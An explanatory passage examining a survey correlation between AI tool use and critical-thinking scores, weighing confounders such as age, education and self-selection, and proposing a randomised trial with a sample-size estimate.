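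The most quoted evidence is a correlation of −0.68 between AI tool use and critical-thinking scores, which Michael Gerlich found in a 2025 survey of 666 people in Britain. If both measures follow a normal curve, people in the heavier-using half would score about 1.1 standard deviations below those in the lighter-using half. That gap is bigger than the one Shen and Tamkin found on a quiz about code that people had just let an AI write. It is hard to believe that a few years of AI use caused the whole gap in people's general thinking.

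Several other explanations are at least as plausible. Younger participants in the survey used AI more and scored lower, and less educated participants also scored lower. Gerlich proposes that AI use leads people to hand over their thinking, which then weakens it. The correlations fit that account, but they would fit just as well if people who already preferred to hand over their thinking were more likely to take up AI. Controlling for age and education helps with part of this, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the AI use or the preference came first.

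Following the same people for several years would show whether their scores fall after they start using AI, but people who take it up may differ in other ways from those who don't. A better option would be a randomised trial, in which researchers could pay a random half of a group of regular users to give up chatbots for six months, and test everyone before and after on reasoning problems they had never practised with AI. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut the sample needed to detect an effect of d = 0.2 from 392 people per group to about 200.
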